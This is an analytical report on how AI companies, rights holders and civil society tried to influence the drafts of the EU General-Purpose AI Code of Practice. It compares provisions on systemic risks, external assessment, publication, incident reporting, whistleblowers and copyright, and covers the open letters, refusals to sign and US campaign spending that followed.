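Writers and other rights holders had complained about the procedure from early on. In *Intellectual property for all!*, published on a German authors' rights site in February 2025, Hornschuh (2025) objected to special rights for AI providers and to the time pressure, and complained that the second draft did not reflect rights holders' comments. Nicole Pfister Fetz, secretary general of the European Writers' Council, asked for a full list of participants but did not get one. During meetings she wrote down the names she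 saw on the screen and looked them up afterwards to find allies. Mateus Carvalho filed a formal request for documents to learn which civil society groups had taken part. The Writers' Council also complained privately to Virkkunen that the procedure was rushed and "highly inappropriate".

These accounts are not fully independent of each other. Pfister Fetz was a source for the April investigation. On the day it came out, her organisation, the European Writers' Council, cited it in *EWC raises concerns of the Code of Practice procedures* (2025) as showing that Big Tech had weakened the Code. Treating the two publications as separate confirmation would count some of the same testimony twice. Hornschuh's article came earlier, but he too drew on LobbyControl's previous work. Rights holders also have a financial interest in a strict copyright chapter, as developers do in a loose one. The rights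 holders' reports of deadlines and missing lists are more useful than their view of the result, because the AI Office could easily have refuted those reports if they were false.

### The consultancies and the complaint to the Ombudsman

The AI Office hired the French consultancy Wavestone, the Italian consultancy Intellera and the Centre for European Policy Studies (CEPS), a Brussels think tank, to help run the process. The researchers found that Microsoft had chosen Wavestone in 2023 to help French companies adopt its AI assistant Copilot, although an earlier report had stated that Wavestone had no providers of general-purpose models among its clients. Wavestone also received a "Microsoft Partner of the Year" award in late 2024, when it was already working on the Code. Accenture, which describes itself as a key partner of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, had bought Intellera in April 2024.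 CEPS's corporate members, who pay €15,000 to €30,000 a year, included Apple, Amazon's cloud business, Google, Meta and Microsoft.

According to insiders, the contractors mostly organised meetings, handled communications and collected questions, but they also reviewed or summarised written comments for the drafters. This last task is the one that could have affected the Code, because the chairs had many submissions to read and tight deadlines, and might well have relied on summaries. A summary could weaken an objection by leaving out its best example. Nobody has produced a summary that did so, and checking would require comparing the summaries with the original comments.

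Christoph Demmke, a professor of public management who has studied conflict-of-interest rules for the European Parliament, told the researchers that such ties are not automatically a conflict of interest. He thought they could still compromise the contractors, and that it was important to know whether the consortium had declared them and whether the Commission had checked. Wavestone would not describe its tasks, citing customer privacy, and the other two did not reply.

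The two campaign groups took the matter to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration in EU institutions. They announced the complaint for 4 June 2025. Their main argument, according to Kroet (2025), *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code*, was that Wavestone and Intellera had a direct commercial interest in the rules. The Commission's tender had excluded firms with conflicting interests that might harm their work on the contract. In a 2020 case, the Ombudsman had already warned against awarding policy contracts to firms with a stake in the market concerned. The groups had criticised the arrangement in April, and Table.Media's *GPAI Code of Conduct* (2025) reported their claim that the Commission had not responded.

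The outcome of the complaint is unclear. In 2026 the Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, named three ongoing inquiries into AI in the EU administration. The Brussels Times' *Complaints to EU Ombudsman surge as AI chatbots reshape watchdog's role* does not list the consultancies among them. She may have closed the complaint, declined to open an inquiry, or classed it under conflicts of interest rather than AI.

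One of the three inquiries examines possible gaps between the AI Act and a related code of practice, apparently the EU Code, including on how companies report energy consumption. Google had asked for less detail on that subject. Another inquiry concerns harmonised standards, which companies will eventually be able to follow instead of the Code. On 27 November 2026, Anjinho asked the Commission to develop these standards more transparently (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

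### Influence that lobbying records miss

A company can influence a policy long before anyone meets about a draft. For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), Kevin Wei, a researcher affiliated with the think tank RAND, and colleagues interviewed 17 experts on AI policy in the United States about how the industry might capture regulation. Fifteen of the experts mentioned agenda-setting, which means influencing which problems and solutions policymakers consider. Thirteen mentioned advocacy, such as lobbying. Ten mentioned influence over academics, and nine mentioned managing the information that reaches policymakers. Seven mentioned the deference that officials may give to high-status companies, and seven mentioned influence over the media.

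The study predates the EU Code and concerns another political system. Its figures count the experts who mentioned each channel, so they do not measure how often a channel works or how much it changes a rule. Experts may have mentioned agenda-setting often because the term is broad. Still, the results suggest a gap in the European evidence, since registers and leaked papers mostly document advocacy.

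The Code's origin may be an example of agenda-setting. Corporate Europe Observatory argues that technology companies won their main victory in December 2023, when negotiators weakened the binding duties on general-purpose models and left important safeguards to a voluntary code. If so, the records from 2024 and 2025 could show a fair argument over the wording of a code that the companies had preferred to a stricter law. But some national governments had also wanted codes of conduct, and nobody can separate their influence from the companies' without a record of the closing talks.

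Later work has examined other lobbying methods and other laws. Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung's *KI-Lobbying im transatlantischen Vergleich* compares AI lobbying in Europe and the United States, and includes the industry's campaign spending. In 2026, LobbyControl and Corporate Europe Observatory compared the Commission's Digital Omnibus proposals with the positions of technology companies and their associations in LobbyControl's *How Big Tech shaped the EU's roll back of digital rights*. This comparison is better evidence of lobbying's effect than a list of meetings, because it examines the proposed rules.

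### Whether the requests changed the text

The records show that companies had the opportunity to influence the EU Code and intended to do so. Proving that they succeeded would also require evidence that the drafters made a change the companies wanted and would not have made it otherwise.

Google's request for "reasonable efforts" on copyright reached the German finance ministry on 17 February 2025. The third draft of the Code, published 22 days later, used the same phrase for checks on other people's datasets. The match suggests that Google may have influenced the wording. But the ministry did not draft the Code, so this would require that the ministry passed the request on or that Google also made it elsewhere. The phrase is also common in legal writing, and the chairs could have chosen it after hearing from smaller developers or from their own lawyers.

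Matches are also easy to find in a long list of requests. Suppose a company makes 20 requests and the drafters grant eight. If civil society groups also got eight of 20, the drafters did not favour the company by that measure, even though its eight matches would look like a strong case when printed beside the new draft. And if the drafters would have made six of those eight changes anyway, the company's lobbying caused only two. A fair test would therefore need the failed and successful requests from all sides, and some idea of the chairs' reasons.

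If the companies did cause the changes, they may have done so because the Commission wanted their signatures, rather than because they had better access. Meta's chief lobbyist had threatened that the company would not sign without significant changes, and Google had cast doubt on its participation. The US government had also sent the Commission a letter opposing the Code. A civil society representative told the researchers that the drafters did not want to give companies everything, "but enough to get them to sign". A company whose signature the Commission badly wanted would have had this bargaining power even if every participant had attended every workshop. More equal access might therefore have made the process fairer without changing much of the text.

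Judgements of the final Code differ too. WITNESS, a human rights group that was critical of industry pressure, calls the result "robust" in *The EU GPAI Code of Practice*. Google announced on 30 July 2025 that it would sign. In a statement quoted in Agence Europe's *Google and xAI announce they will adhere to AI Code of Practice*, Google said the final version "comes closer" to supporting Europe's economic goals, but it still objected to departures from EU copyright law and to steps that slow approvals.

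## What changed between drafts of the EU Code

The chairs and vice-chairs who drafted the EU Code published every version, so anyone can compare the wording. They issued the *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver, Peukert, Samwald and colleagues, 2024) in November 2024, the *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver, Peukert, Samwald and colleagues, 2024) in December, and the *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver, Peukert, Samwald and colleagues, 2025) in March 2025. The final text followed in July.

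The chairs explained some of their choices in the drafts. The second draft has boxes headed "Explanation of changes", which summarise what providers and others wanted and how the chairs responded. In the opening statement of the third draft, the chairs gave only general aims, such as streamlining the structure and simplifying the Code.

Industry's requests are easiest to find in the German parliament's lobbying register. Besides Google's papers, it contains two unsigned papers that argue the developers' case, *Key opportunities for improvement in the EU AI Act's second draft* and *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice*.

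### What the final Safety and Security chapter requires

The final chapter, *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), starts by requiring each signatory to write a safety framework that defines tiers of risk, explains which tiers it would accept, and describes the safeguards it would need at each tier. The signatory must also estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier its models have reached so far. If governments or other outsiders have a say in whether a model goes ahead, the framework must describe how.

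Before releasing a model, the company does a full assessment in which it identifies the systemic risks, analyses each one, and decides whether they are acceptable. If they aren't, it adds safeguards and repeats the assessment. To model and estimate each risk, it uses tests of the model and other evidence, such as incident databases and reviews of the training data. It monitors the model after release. Throughout development, it also runs lighter tests, which can be automated, at trigger points it chooses, such as after a certain amount of training.

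The company must review its framework at least every 12 months, and sooner if it has reason to think the framework no longer works. The review must record each time the company broke its own rules, and why. The AI Office must receive an unredacted copy of the framework and every update within five business days.

The first draft, from November 2024, required these reviews once a year, and the second, from December, required them at least every six months. Google complained about six-monthly reports, and *Key opportunities for improvement* asked for updates only when a model's risks changed substantially. The final text weakened the second draft's requirement by returning to a yearly review, as in the first draft, with earlier reviews when circumstances demand.

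### The list of systemic risks

The first draft required every signatory to treat six risks as systemic: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, loss of control over autonomous models, automated AI research, large-scale manipulation, and large-scale illegal discrimination. Signatories "may identify" others, such as mass surveillance.

In the second draft, the chairs merged automated research into "loss of human oversight", which left five risks. They also made the rest of the list firmer by requiring signatories to "commit to considering" further risks, including invasions of privacy, child sexual abuse material and intimate images shared without consent.

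The third draft reversed this for fundamental rights. It took discrimination off the compulsory list, as Google and Microsoft had asked, and put it with other rights risks in an appendix of risks "for potential consideration". 5Rights Foundation's *Joint letter on behalf of Civil Society participants* (2025) objected that the change would also affect other parts of the Code: external assessors would examine only the risks a provider had itself identified, and a provider could withhold information from European businesses using its model if the information concerned a risk the provider had not selected.

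The chairs had a legal argument for the change. The AI Act defines a systemic risk as one "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of the most advanced models. A model several years old can reject job applicants because of their ethnicity, so on a strict reading discrimination is not specific to the newest models. The Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, argued in *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) that this reading would exclude every rights risk that did not come from a model's technical lead over others, however serious the harm. The definition gives both sides some support, because it also names fundamental rights among the things a systemic risk can damage.

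The final text requires every signatory to assess four risks: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. Samwald and colleagues also added a requirement that signatories list other risks their models could pose, working from broad types that include risks to fundamental rights, and then decide which of them are systemic. A company therefore has to consider discrimination, but may conclude that its model poses no systemic risk of it.

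The final version is closer to what industry wanted than to the first two drafts, though better for rights groups than the third. Industry did not get everything. *Key Considerations on the third draft* asked the chairs to take harmful manipulation off the compulsory list as well, arguing that it depends mostly on how a finished product uses the model, but the chairs kept it.

### External assessment, worked through in full

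In the first draft, signatories had to ensure "sufficient independent expert testing before deployment". The draft included no exemption and did not specify how much testing would be sufficient. The chairs asked readers when such testing might be unnecessary or counterproductive.

In the second draft, the chairs reported that some respondents wanted stricter requirements and others wanted external assessment to be entirely voluntary. Providers said that there were too few qualified assessors, that the work could be onerous and unnecessary, and that the rule might turn into a system of approval before release. In response, the chairs limited the requirement to companies that could not show that their model added no risk beyond that of models already on the EU market, or that lacked the expertise to assess the risk themselves. If such a company looked for an assessor in good faith and found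 none, it could rely on its own assessment.

The third draft reversed this. A company now had to obtain an external assessment "unless the model can be deemed sufficiently safe", so it had to justify going without one. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body that criticised much of the draft, welcomed the change because it made it harder for companies to exempt themselves. The think tank interface wanted to go further and exempt companies only if they had searched for four weeks without finding a qualified assessor.

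The industry paper *Key Considerations on the third draft* proposed that the Code merely encourage external assessment, and only if the model posed additional risks, the company lacked the expertise, and it could find an assessor. The second draft had made external assessment a duty if either of the first two conditions was met. Under the paper's proposal, the Code would not have encouraged a company with a good testing team to seek external assessment, however dangerous its model. The paper's legal argument was stronger, since Recital 114 of the Act allows providers to choose internal or external testing as appropriate.

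The final text keeps the duty but adds two exemptions. One applies if the model is similarly safe to, or safer than, a reference model whose risks have already been found acceptable. The company needs detailed knowledge of the reference model, so it will usually have to use one of its own. The other applies if the company cannot find a qualified evaluator despite an early search, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, the same four weeks that interface had proposed.

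Suppose a developer releases ten models in a year and must assess each for the four compulsory risks, which makes 40 assessments. Seven are updates no more capable than their predecessors, and three are real advances. The developer has the expertise to run every test itself. No outside evaluator is available to assess the risk from weapons of mass destruction, because the few qualified people are busy. A competitor already sells models as risky as two of the three advances.

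Under the final text, the seven updates are exempt, which removes 28 of the 40 assessments. Three of the remaining 12 concern weapons of mass destruction and have no available evaluator, so outsiders carry out the other nine.

The second draft would have required only three outside assessments. It compared a new model with everything on the EU market, so the competitor's products would have excused two of the three advances. That would have left four assessments, one of which had no evaluator. Under interface's proposal, outsiders would have done 30, with only the ten assessments concerning weapons of mass destruction exempt. The industry paper's proposal would have neither required nor encouraged any.

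| Version | External assessments required, out of 40 |
|---|---|
| interface's proposal | 30 |
| Final text, July 2025 | 9 |
| Second draft, December 2024 | 3 |
| Industry paper's proposal | 0 |

The final Code requires external assessment, but a reader who checked only for that requirement might not realise that in this example it applies less than a quarter of the time. That share is a poor measure of how much danger goes unexamined, because most of the exempt assessments concern updates that add no new capabilities. The three assessments for weapons of mass destruction that go without external testing matter far more than the 28 for updates, on which scarce evaluators would have spent much of their year under interface's rule.

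The exemption for similar models could also allow larger differences over time. Suppose a difference of one point on a 100-point test counts as negligible, and each new model scores one point more than the last. If the AI Office accepts an exempt model as the reference for the next one, after eight releases the newest model could score eight points above the last externally tested model. The AI Office could prevent this by requiring companies to compare each new model with the last one tested externally.

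The scope of outsiders' work also narrowed. The third draft called for them to provide "systemic risk assessments, including model evaluations". The final duty covers only model evaluations, so an outsider could test whether a model can help build a weapon without reviewing the company's judgement that the risk is acceptable. After release, companies must still give a suitable number of independent evaluators free access. *Key opportunities for improvement* had objected to "non-restrictive" access as going far beyond existing practice.

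The final rule is closer to what interface and the Ada Lovelace Institute wanted than to the voluntary system industry asked for, but its exemption for similar models leaves it well short of interface's proposal.

### What companies must publish

The publication requirements are the clearest example of the Code being weakened, and the chairs themselves linked part of that change to the companies. The first draft required signatories to publish their safety frameworks and their reports on individual models. They could black out details that would increase systemic risk, or commercial information if disclosing it would do more harm than good.

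The second draft let companies publish "similar documents" instead, such as the model cards or system cards that developers already release with new models. The chairs wrote that they had eased the rule because providers considered publishing full reports too burdensome and beyond the Act's requirements. They presented the right to remove sensitive commercial information as part of this concession, but the first draft already contained it in almost the same words.

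The third draft required publication only "where necessary" for assessing and reducing systemic risk. The final text keeps that condition and requires only summaries of the framework and the model report. A company need not publish a model report summary for a model that qualifies as similarly safe or safer, so a model exempted from external evaluation on that ground may also have no public summary.

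The legal argument explains this change better than industry's technical expertise does. Engineers can identify details that would help an attacker, but the first draft already let companies remove those. Article 55 of the Act, which sets the duties for models with systemic risk, doesn't mention publishing a safety report, so the chairs could have accepted the legal argument without giving in to pressure. Whatever their reason, the final text is much closer to industry's position. The public lost more than the regulator, which still receives the unredacted framework.

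### Reporting serious incidents

The changes to incident reporting went against industry on timing but in its favor on near misses. These are events that almost caused serious harm, such as a model giving working instructions for an attack that police then prevented. The first draft required companies to report both near misses and serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay".

Respondents generally liked the idea of reporting serious incidents but wanted to know what counted as one. The second draft adopted the Act's definition, which covers deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of laws protecting fundamental rights. Companies were to concentrate on the kinds that are easier to detect, and the list of those kinds left out breaches of fundamental rights. The Code now only "encouraged" companies to report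 near misses. The chairs explained that the first draft had mentioned near misses in one place but not in another, an inconsistency they could also have removed by requiring reports in both places.

The third draft appears to have brought back the reporting of near misses, judging by a complaint in *Key Considerations on the third draft*. The paper asked the chairs to make any reporting beyond confirmed incidents voluntary, arguing that the scope was unclear and the work would take staff away from real emergencies.

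The final text sets deadlines for a company's first report after it learns of its model's involvement in an incident: two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for other serious harm, including breaches of fundamental rights. These deadlines are much easier to enforce than a requirement to report "without undue delay". The text imposes no general duty to report near misses, but it requires companies to consider them when identifying risks and to treat them as a possible reason to review the framework early.

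Industry's argument about scope is reasonable, since people can disagree about how close a near miss came to causing harm. But in new technologies near misses may be the only warning before a disaster, and competitors can't learn from the ones a company keeps to itself. The final rule gives industry most of what it wanted on near misses and the regulator firmer rules for everything else.

### Protecting whistleblowers

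The first draft committed signatories to setting up whistleblowing channels, protecting people who used them, and telling employees about any AI Office mailbox for complaints. In response to what the chairs called "a variety of stakeholders", the second draft spelled out the main duties in the EU's whistleblower directive. A company with more than 50 employees would have to acknowledge a report within seven days and respond within three months. The draft's suggested indicators of good performance included a way to report anonymously.

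The third draft dropped most of this. In it, companies promised not to retaliate against "any worker" who told the authorities about systemic risks, and to remind staff of the mailbox once a year, if one existed. The Ada Lovelace Institute described the protections as "seemingly stripped back". They were broader in scope, however, because the promise applied to companies of any size and to information about risks whether or not anyone had broken a law.

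The final text has no separate commitment on whistleblowers. It lists non-retaliation as one example of a healthy "risk culture", under the commitment on internal responsibility for risk. This is weaker than a separate commitment because a company could point to other signs of a healthy culture instead.

The directive applies to breaches of the AI Act anyway, as Samwald and colleagues acknowledge, so an employee in Paris loses little. An employee in San Francisco who reports a danger that breaks no EU law probably loses more, and many frontier developers have most of their staff in the United States.

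The final text is therefore further from what whistleblowers' supporters wanted than any of the drafts. Yet neither unsigned industry paper mentions whistleblowers. Companies may have raised the subject in the provider workshops, or the chairs may have decided that repeating the directive was pointless. The documents don't support one explanation over the other.

### Copyright and "best efforts"

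European law lets copyright owners opt out of having their work copied for data mining, which includes most AI training. They usually do this with robots.txt, a website file that lists the pages automated programs should not visit. All four texts require companies to obey it. The texts differ more on other machine-readable signals, such as a label attached to a photograph.

For these signals, the first draft required companies to make "best efforts", and the second draft added that the efforts should be "proportionate to their size and capacities". The third draft kept "best efforts", although Google had wanted "reasonable efforts", which lawyers usually consider a lower standard. The final text uses neither phrase. Companies commit to identify and comply with the signals, but only those that a standards body has adopted, or that are technically workable and already in wide use among rights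 holders.

This helps rights holders who use a common signal but leaves those who use an unusual one worse off. Suppose photographers use ten kinds of label and only two are common enough to qualify. Under the drafts, a company had to try to respect all ten but could argue that it had done its best. Under the final text, it must respect the two and can ignore the other eight.

The rules on datasets bought or collected from others weakened more clearly. The first draft required "reasonable copyright due diligence". The second required companies to seek assurances from the seller, judge whether they were plausible, and sometimes check random samples. *Key opportunities for improvement* asked the chairs to delete this measure, arguing that it would make companies prove their innocence. The third draft shortened it and the final text omitted it, so industry got more on this point than Google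 had asked for.

Other copyright duties became stronger. The first draft only "encouraged" companies to handle complaints, but the second required larger companies to accept them. The third allowed companies to refuse complaints that were "manifestly unfounded or excessive", as ActuIA, a French publication on AI, noted. The final text requires companies to deal with each complaint diligently and within a reasonable time, unless it is manifestly unfounded or repeats one they have already answered. Companies must also take technical measures to stop their models reproducing protected works unlawfully.

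The rule on pirate websites became narrower but easier to check. The first draft called for "reasonable measures" to avoid pirated sources, such as using a European Commission watch list. The final text covers only sites that courts or public authorities in Europe have recognised as persistent commercial infringers. Companies no longer have to guess which sites count, but the rule does not stop them from copying from a new pirate site until a court or authority has recognised it as one.

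Rights holders gained more on opt-outs and complaints than their protests might suggest, but the changes on datasets benefited companies. For a photographer whose pictures reached a developer through someone else's dataset, losing the dataset checks probably matters more than the gains on opt-outs and complaints.

### The six provisions side by side

| Provision | November 2024 | December 2024 | March 2025 | July 2025 | Final text is closer to |
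|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Systemic risks | Six compulsory, including discrimination | Five compulsory; must consider other rights risks | Four compulsory; rights risks optional | Four compulsory; must consider rights risks | Industry on discrimination; civil society on manipulation |
| External assessor before release | "Sufficient" testing | Only if added risk or too little expertise | Required unless "sufficiently safe" | Required, with two exemptions | Civil society |
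| Publication | Framework and model reports | The same, or "similar documents" | Information "where necessary" | Summaries, where necessary | Industry |
| Serious incidents | Report, including near misses | Near misses "encouraged" | Near misses included again | Fixed deadlines; no general duty on near misses | Industry on near misses; neither side on deadlines |
| Whistleblowers | Channels and protection | Directive's duties spelled out | No retaliation; yearly reminder | Examples of good culture | No known request |
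| Copyright | "Best efforts" on opt-outs; dataset checks | "Proportionate" best efforts; detailed checks | "Best efforts"; shorter checks | Firm duty on common signals; no dataset checks | Rights holders on opt-outs and complaints; industry on datasets |

### What a comparison of drafts can prove

A draft can match an earlier request without having been changed because of it. The second draft, published two months before Google asked for "reasonable efforts" in checking datasets, already required "reasonable and proportionate efforts" for the same checks. So although the third draft seemed to grant Google's request, the request can at most have encouraged the chairs to keep words they had already chosen.

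Even when a request clearly came before a change, the chairs may have found it convincing. The explanatory boxes in the second draft come closest to evidence of cause, because in them the chairs link several changes to what providers told them. For example, providers feared that having to submit the report on each new model in advance would amount to asking permission, so the chairs moved the deadline to the day of release. The boxes don't show whether the chairs agreed with the providers or only wanted them to sign. The final text has no comparable explanations, so the deletion of the dataset checks is harder to interpret than the earlier changes.

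Only some of the cuts between drafts weakened the Code. The second draft had dozens of performance indicators, which the chairs dropped from the third draft while promising sharper reporting duties. One indicator measured the share of risk tiers for which a company had described safeguards or stated that none existed yet. A company could have scored 100% by stating that it had no safeguards, so the public lost nothing when the indicator was deleted. Another gave external assessors access to a released model within 30 days of asking, and deleting it made delays harder to challenge. The chairs described the third draft's copyright section as "simplified and clearer" in their note on it, while ActuIA found its tone less incisive, and both descriptions can be accurate.

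The drafters may have expected to bargain and asked for more in the first draft than they hoped to get, which would have made some retreat likely. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, read the early changes more favourably. In *Feedback on the Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, he wrote that the chairs were "reducing both overreach and under-reach", and took this as a sign that the feedback was working reasonably well.

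The Code looks stronger when compared with what companies were already doing than with its own first draft. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group at Georgetown University, judged that the final safety chapter "goes far beyond current industry practices". The Ada Lovelace Institute had found the third draft's safeguards "considerably diluted" from the first.

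## Open letters, refusals to sign and campaign money

Companies also disputed the EU Code publicly, through open letters, press statements and threats not to sign, mostly between February and August 2025. In the United States, the main dispute was over state laws, and executives, investors and Meta committed tens of millions of dollars to election campaigns.

### How to recognise coordination

Pushback is coordinated when companies agree on what to ask for or when to ask for it. Outsiders can check for four signs of this: a letter signed by several companies, the same wording in their separate documents, statements made at the same time, and statements made through a trade association or campaign group that several of them fund. Without coordinating, two developers might both oppose publishing safety reports because each fears helping its competitors.

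A joint signature is the strongest sign of coordination, because it proves agreement on that text. A trade association's statement shows that its members pay for joint representation, but some of them may disagree with it. Shared wording is good evidence if the passage is long or unusual, like the identical request about discrimination that Google and Microsoft sent to governments. It is weak evidence if lawyers use the phrase every day. Common timing is the weakest sign, because a shared deadline can explain it. The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models were due to begin on 2 August 2025, so anyone who wanted to stop them had to object before then.

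Coordination is not improper in itself, and rights groups and academics also coordinated to oppose any delay, in EDRi's *Open Joint Letter against the Delaying and Reopening of the AI Act* (2025). But coordination among companies raises the stakes, because the EU Code could survive one developer's refusal to sign and might not have survived a joint refusal by several large ones.

### The "stop the clock" letter

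On 3 July 2025 the heads of 46 European companies, forums and associations asked the European Commission in an open letter to suspend much of the AI Act for two years. They included managers from Airbus, ASML, Lufthansa, Mercedes-Benz and the French developer Mistral, according to heise online's *Almost 50 European company bosses call for pause in AI Act implementation*. The EU AI Champions Initiative, a business group led by the American venture capital firm General Catalyst, published the letter and now lists 58 signatories.

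The signatories wanted the pause to cover the duties for general-purpose models, which were a month away, and the rules for high-risk systems (AI used in sensitive areas such as hiring or credit), which were due in August 2026. They called EU regulation "unclear, overlapping and increasingly complex" and pointed out that the Code had still not appeared.

The letter was coordinated, but it is weak evidence about frontier developers. None of the large American developers signed it. Many signatories, such as the supermarket chain Carrefour and the sugar producer Südzucker, are not known for building general-purpose models and probably cared more about the high-risk rules. Only two of the 58, Mistral and the image-model developer Black Forest Labs, are also on the Commission's list of companies that signed the Code. Both asked for a pause and then signed the Code, so supporting the letter was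 not a threat to refuse.

On 30 June, three days before the chief executives' letter, 33 startup founders and investors published a similar one. They called the Code "incomplete", according to *EU Rules for General Purpose AI Model Developers Are Ready* (Caroli and Uuk, 2025). Sifted, a news site about European startups, named the heads of the scooter company Voi and the legal software company Legora among the signatories.

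The timing of the two letters might reflect a single campaign, but both groups could also have been responding to the same debate and deadline. EDRi noted that the idea of a "stop the clock" mechanism was already circulating around meetings of the EU's national governments in June, and the chief executives welcomed "recent discussions" of a postponement. Companies may also have helped to start that debate in private, but the letters don't show whether they did.

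### A trade association and the US government

CCIA Europe, a trade association whose members include Amazon, Apple, Google and Meta, criticised the Code on the day it came out. In CCIA Europe's *AI Act* (2025), policy manager Boniface de Champris called the safety measures "overly prescriptive", giving external evaluations as an example. He thought the copyright chapter had become worse, with new rules on complaints, search engines and opt-outs. He also asked for more time to comply and argued that signatories would be at a disadvantage to companies that did not sign.

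Amazon and Google signed anyway about three weeks later, while Meta refused, so the association's statement was a poor guide to what its members would do.

A second association, BSA, represents software companies such as Microsoft and Adobe. Stieffatre reported in *Following publication of code of practice on AI models* that BSA also wanted more time but was friendlier to the text. It praised the protection of trade secrets and the closer match with the AI Act. The two associations disagreed about much of the Code, as one would expect if each had consulted its own members.

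Earlier, in April 2025, the US Mission to the EU wrote to the Commission and several European governments. The Star's *US pressures Europe to ditch AI rulebook* (2025), which carried Bloomberg's reporting, said the letter argued against adopting the Code in its current form. Agence Europe's *European Commission will not back down on implementation of Code of Practice* reported a stronger demand, that the Commission withdraw the Code, and quoted the phrase "excessively burdensome". The Commission confirmed receiving the letter but did not abandon the Code.

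The Mission's objection was similar to Meta's earlier complaint of "regulatory overreach". But the Trump administration opposed EU digital rules in general, so it had its own reasons to write the letter. Showing coordination would require evidence that companies asked for it or helped write it.

### Who signed and who refused

In February 2025, long before Meta saw the final text of the Code, its chief global affairs officer, Joel Kaplan, announced that the company would not sign. He confirmed the refusal on 18 July. Kroet (2025), in *Meta rebuffs EU's AI Code of Practice*, reported both statements and quoted Kaplan as saying that "Europe is heading down the wrong path on AI". Kaplan objected that the Code created legal uncertainties for developers and that some of its measures went far beyond the scope of the AI Act.

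CCIA Europe had made both complaints eight days earlier in similar words. Meta is a member, so the two may have coordinated their message, but "legal uncertainty" and "beyond the scope" are standard phrases in disputes over regulation. Kaplan clearly did draw on the "stop the clock" letter. In the post quoted in LatestLY's *Meta refuses to sign EU's AI code of practice*, he cited it as a sign that Europe's largest businesses shared Meta's concerns. He did not mention that one of its signatories, Mistral, was a competing developer that later signed the Code.

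Refusing to sign was an odd way for Meta to reduce legal uncertainty, since it still has to persuade the AI Office that it complies with the Act. Refusal makes more sense if Meta's main worry was being held to promises the Act does not require. A company that refuses alone can also avoid a code's commitments while other companies' signatures keep the code in use.

xAI took a different position. On 31 July it announced that it would sign only the Safety and Security chapter, according to The Standard's *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security*. It called other parts of the Act and the Code "profoundly detrimental to innovation" and the copyright rules "clearly over-reach", as quoted in The Decoder's *Google agrees to sign the EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). Google also disliked the copyright rules but signed all three chapters. The three companies had overlapping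 complaints and made three different decisions, which looks more like separate objection than a common plan.

The European Commission listed 21 full signatories in September 2026, plus xAI for its one chapter:

- **Large American companies:** Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, OpenAI and ServiceNow
- **Other signatories:** AI Studio Delta, Aleph Alpha, Almawave, Black Forest Labs, Bria AI, Cohere, Domyn, Dweve, Fastweb, LINAGORA, Mistral AI, Open Hippo, Pleias and WRITER

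Meta is still not on the European Commission's list of signatories, and neither are Apple or the Chinese developers Alibaba and DeepSeek. The list has fewer than the 26 signatories it had in August 2025, but the major companies in Kroet's first report (Amazon, Google, IBM, Microsoft and OpenAI) all remain. Accexible, which was on an earlier version, is no longer listed.

Meta could still change its mind, because the European Commission set no deadline for signing. The signatories have formed a taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, to work out how to apply the Code consistently. Until Meta signs, it presumably has less say in how the Code is interpreted in practice.

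### What the pressure obtained

The Code came out on 10 July 2025 instead of 2 May. A Commission official told Kroet that people had asked for more time to comment. Caroli and Uuk attributed the delay partly to criticism from American technology companies and the Trump administration. Both may be true, since companies could have been among those asking for time. But rights holders had also complained of being rushed, so not everyone who wanted more time wanted a weaker Code. The open letters of 30 June and 3 July came too late to have caused the delay.

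If the Code had appeared on 2 May, companies would have had 92 days to prepare before their duties began, but the delay left them with 23. This strengthened the argument for a pause, whoever was responsible for the delay. heise online reported that the Commission's Henna Virkkunen would consider postponing the rules only if the Code was not ready in time. Until the Code was published, a company that wanted a postponement therefore had a reason to welcome further delay.

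The Commission refused the two-year pause. Agence Europe's *Despite appeal from industry, European Commission not opening door* reported that the Commission was not offering a general grace period, and ActuIA's *Stop the Clock* reported that the Commission insisted on the legal deadlines. The duties for general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025 as planned, and the later enforcement dates did not change either.

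The signatories had more success with the rules on high-risk systems, which the Digital Omnibus on AI postponed in 2026. The campaign to extend the delay to general-purpose models continued while the Omnibus was being negotiated. *Stellungnahme Gutachten SG2603310073*, a 2026 paper in the German parliament's lobbying register, asked for a pause of "the full AI framework" because the proposed delay covered only the high-risk rules.

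The same companies made both requests in the same letter, so the number and prominence of the signatories cannot explain why only one succeeded. One difference is that the Code was ready by August 2025, while the technical standards for high-risk systems were still in preparation. Another is that the high-risk rules affect many more European businesses, which gave national governments more reason to help. The outcome fits both the practical explanation and the political one.

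Critics focus more on lobbying. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl accused technology companies of shaping the Digital Omnibus. The Business and Human Rights Centre invited the companies to respond (*EU*), but Google, Meta and Microsoft did not. Their silence is little evidence either way. Amnesty International's *Open Letter* objected to both the procedure and the content, arguing that the Commission's proposal went far beyond the "technical changes" it was supposed to contain.

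### Campaign money in the United States

Super PACs are American political committees that may raise unlimited money from people and companies and spend it on election advertising, as long as they act independently of candidates. The largest network of AI super PACs, Leading the Future, started in August 2025. It wants light regulation and a single set of national rules that overrides state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). Its main donors are Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, the founders of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, who gave $25 million each. OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and his wife Anna personally gave $12.5 million each.

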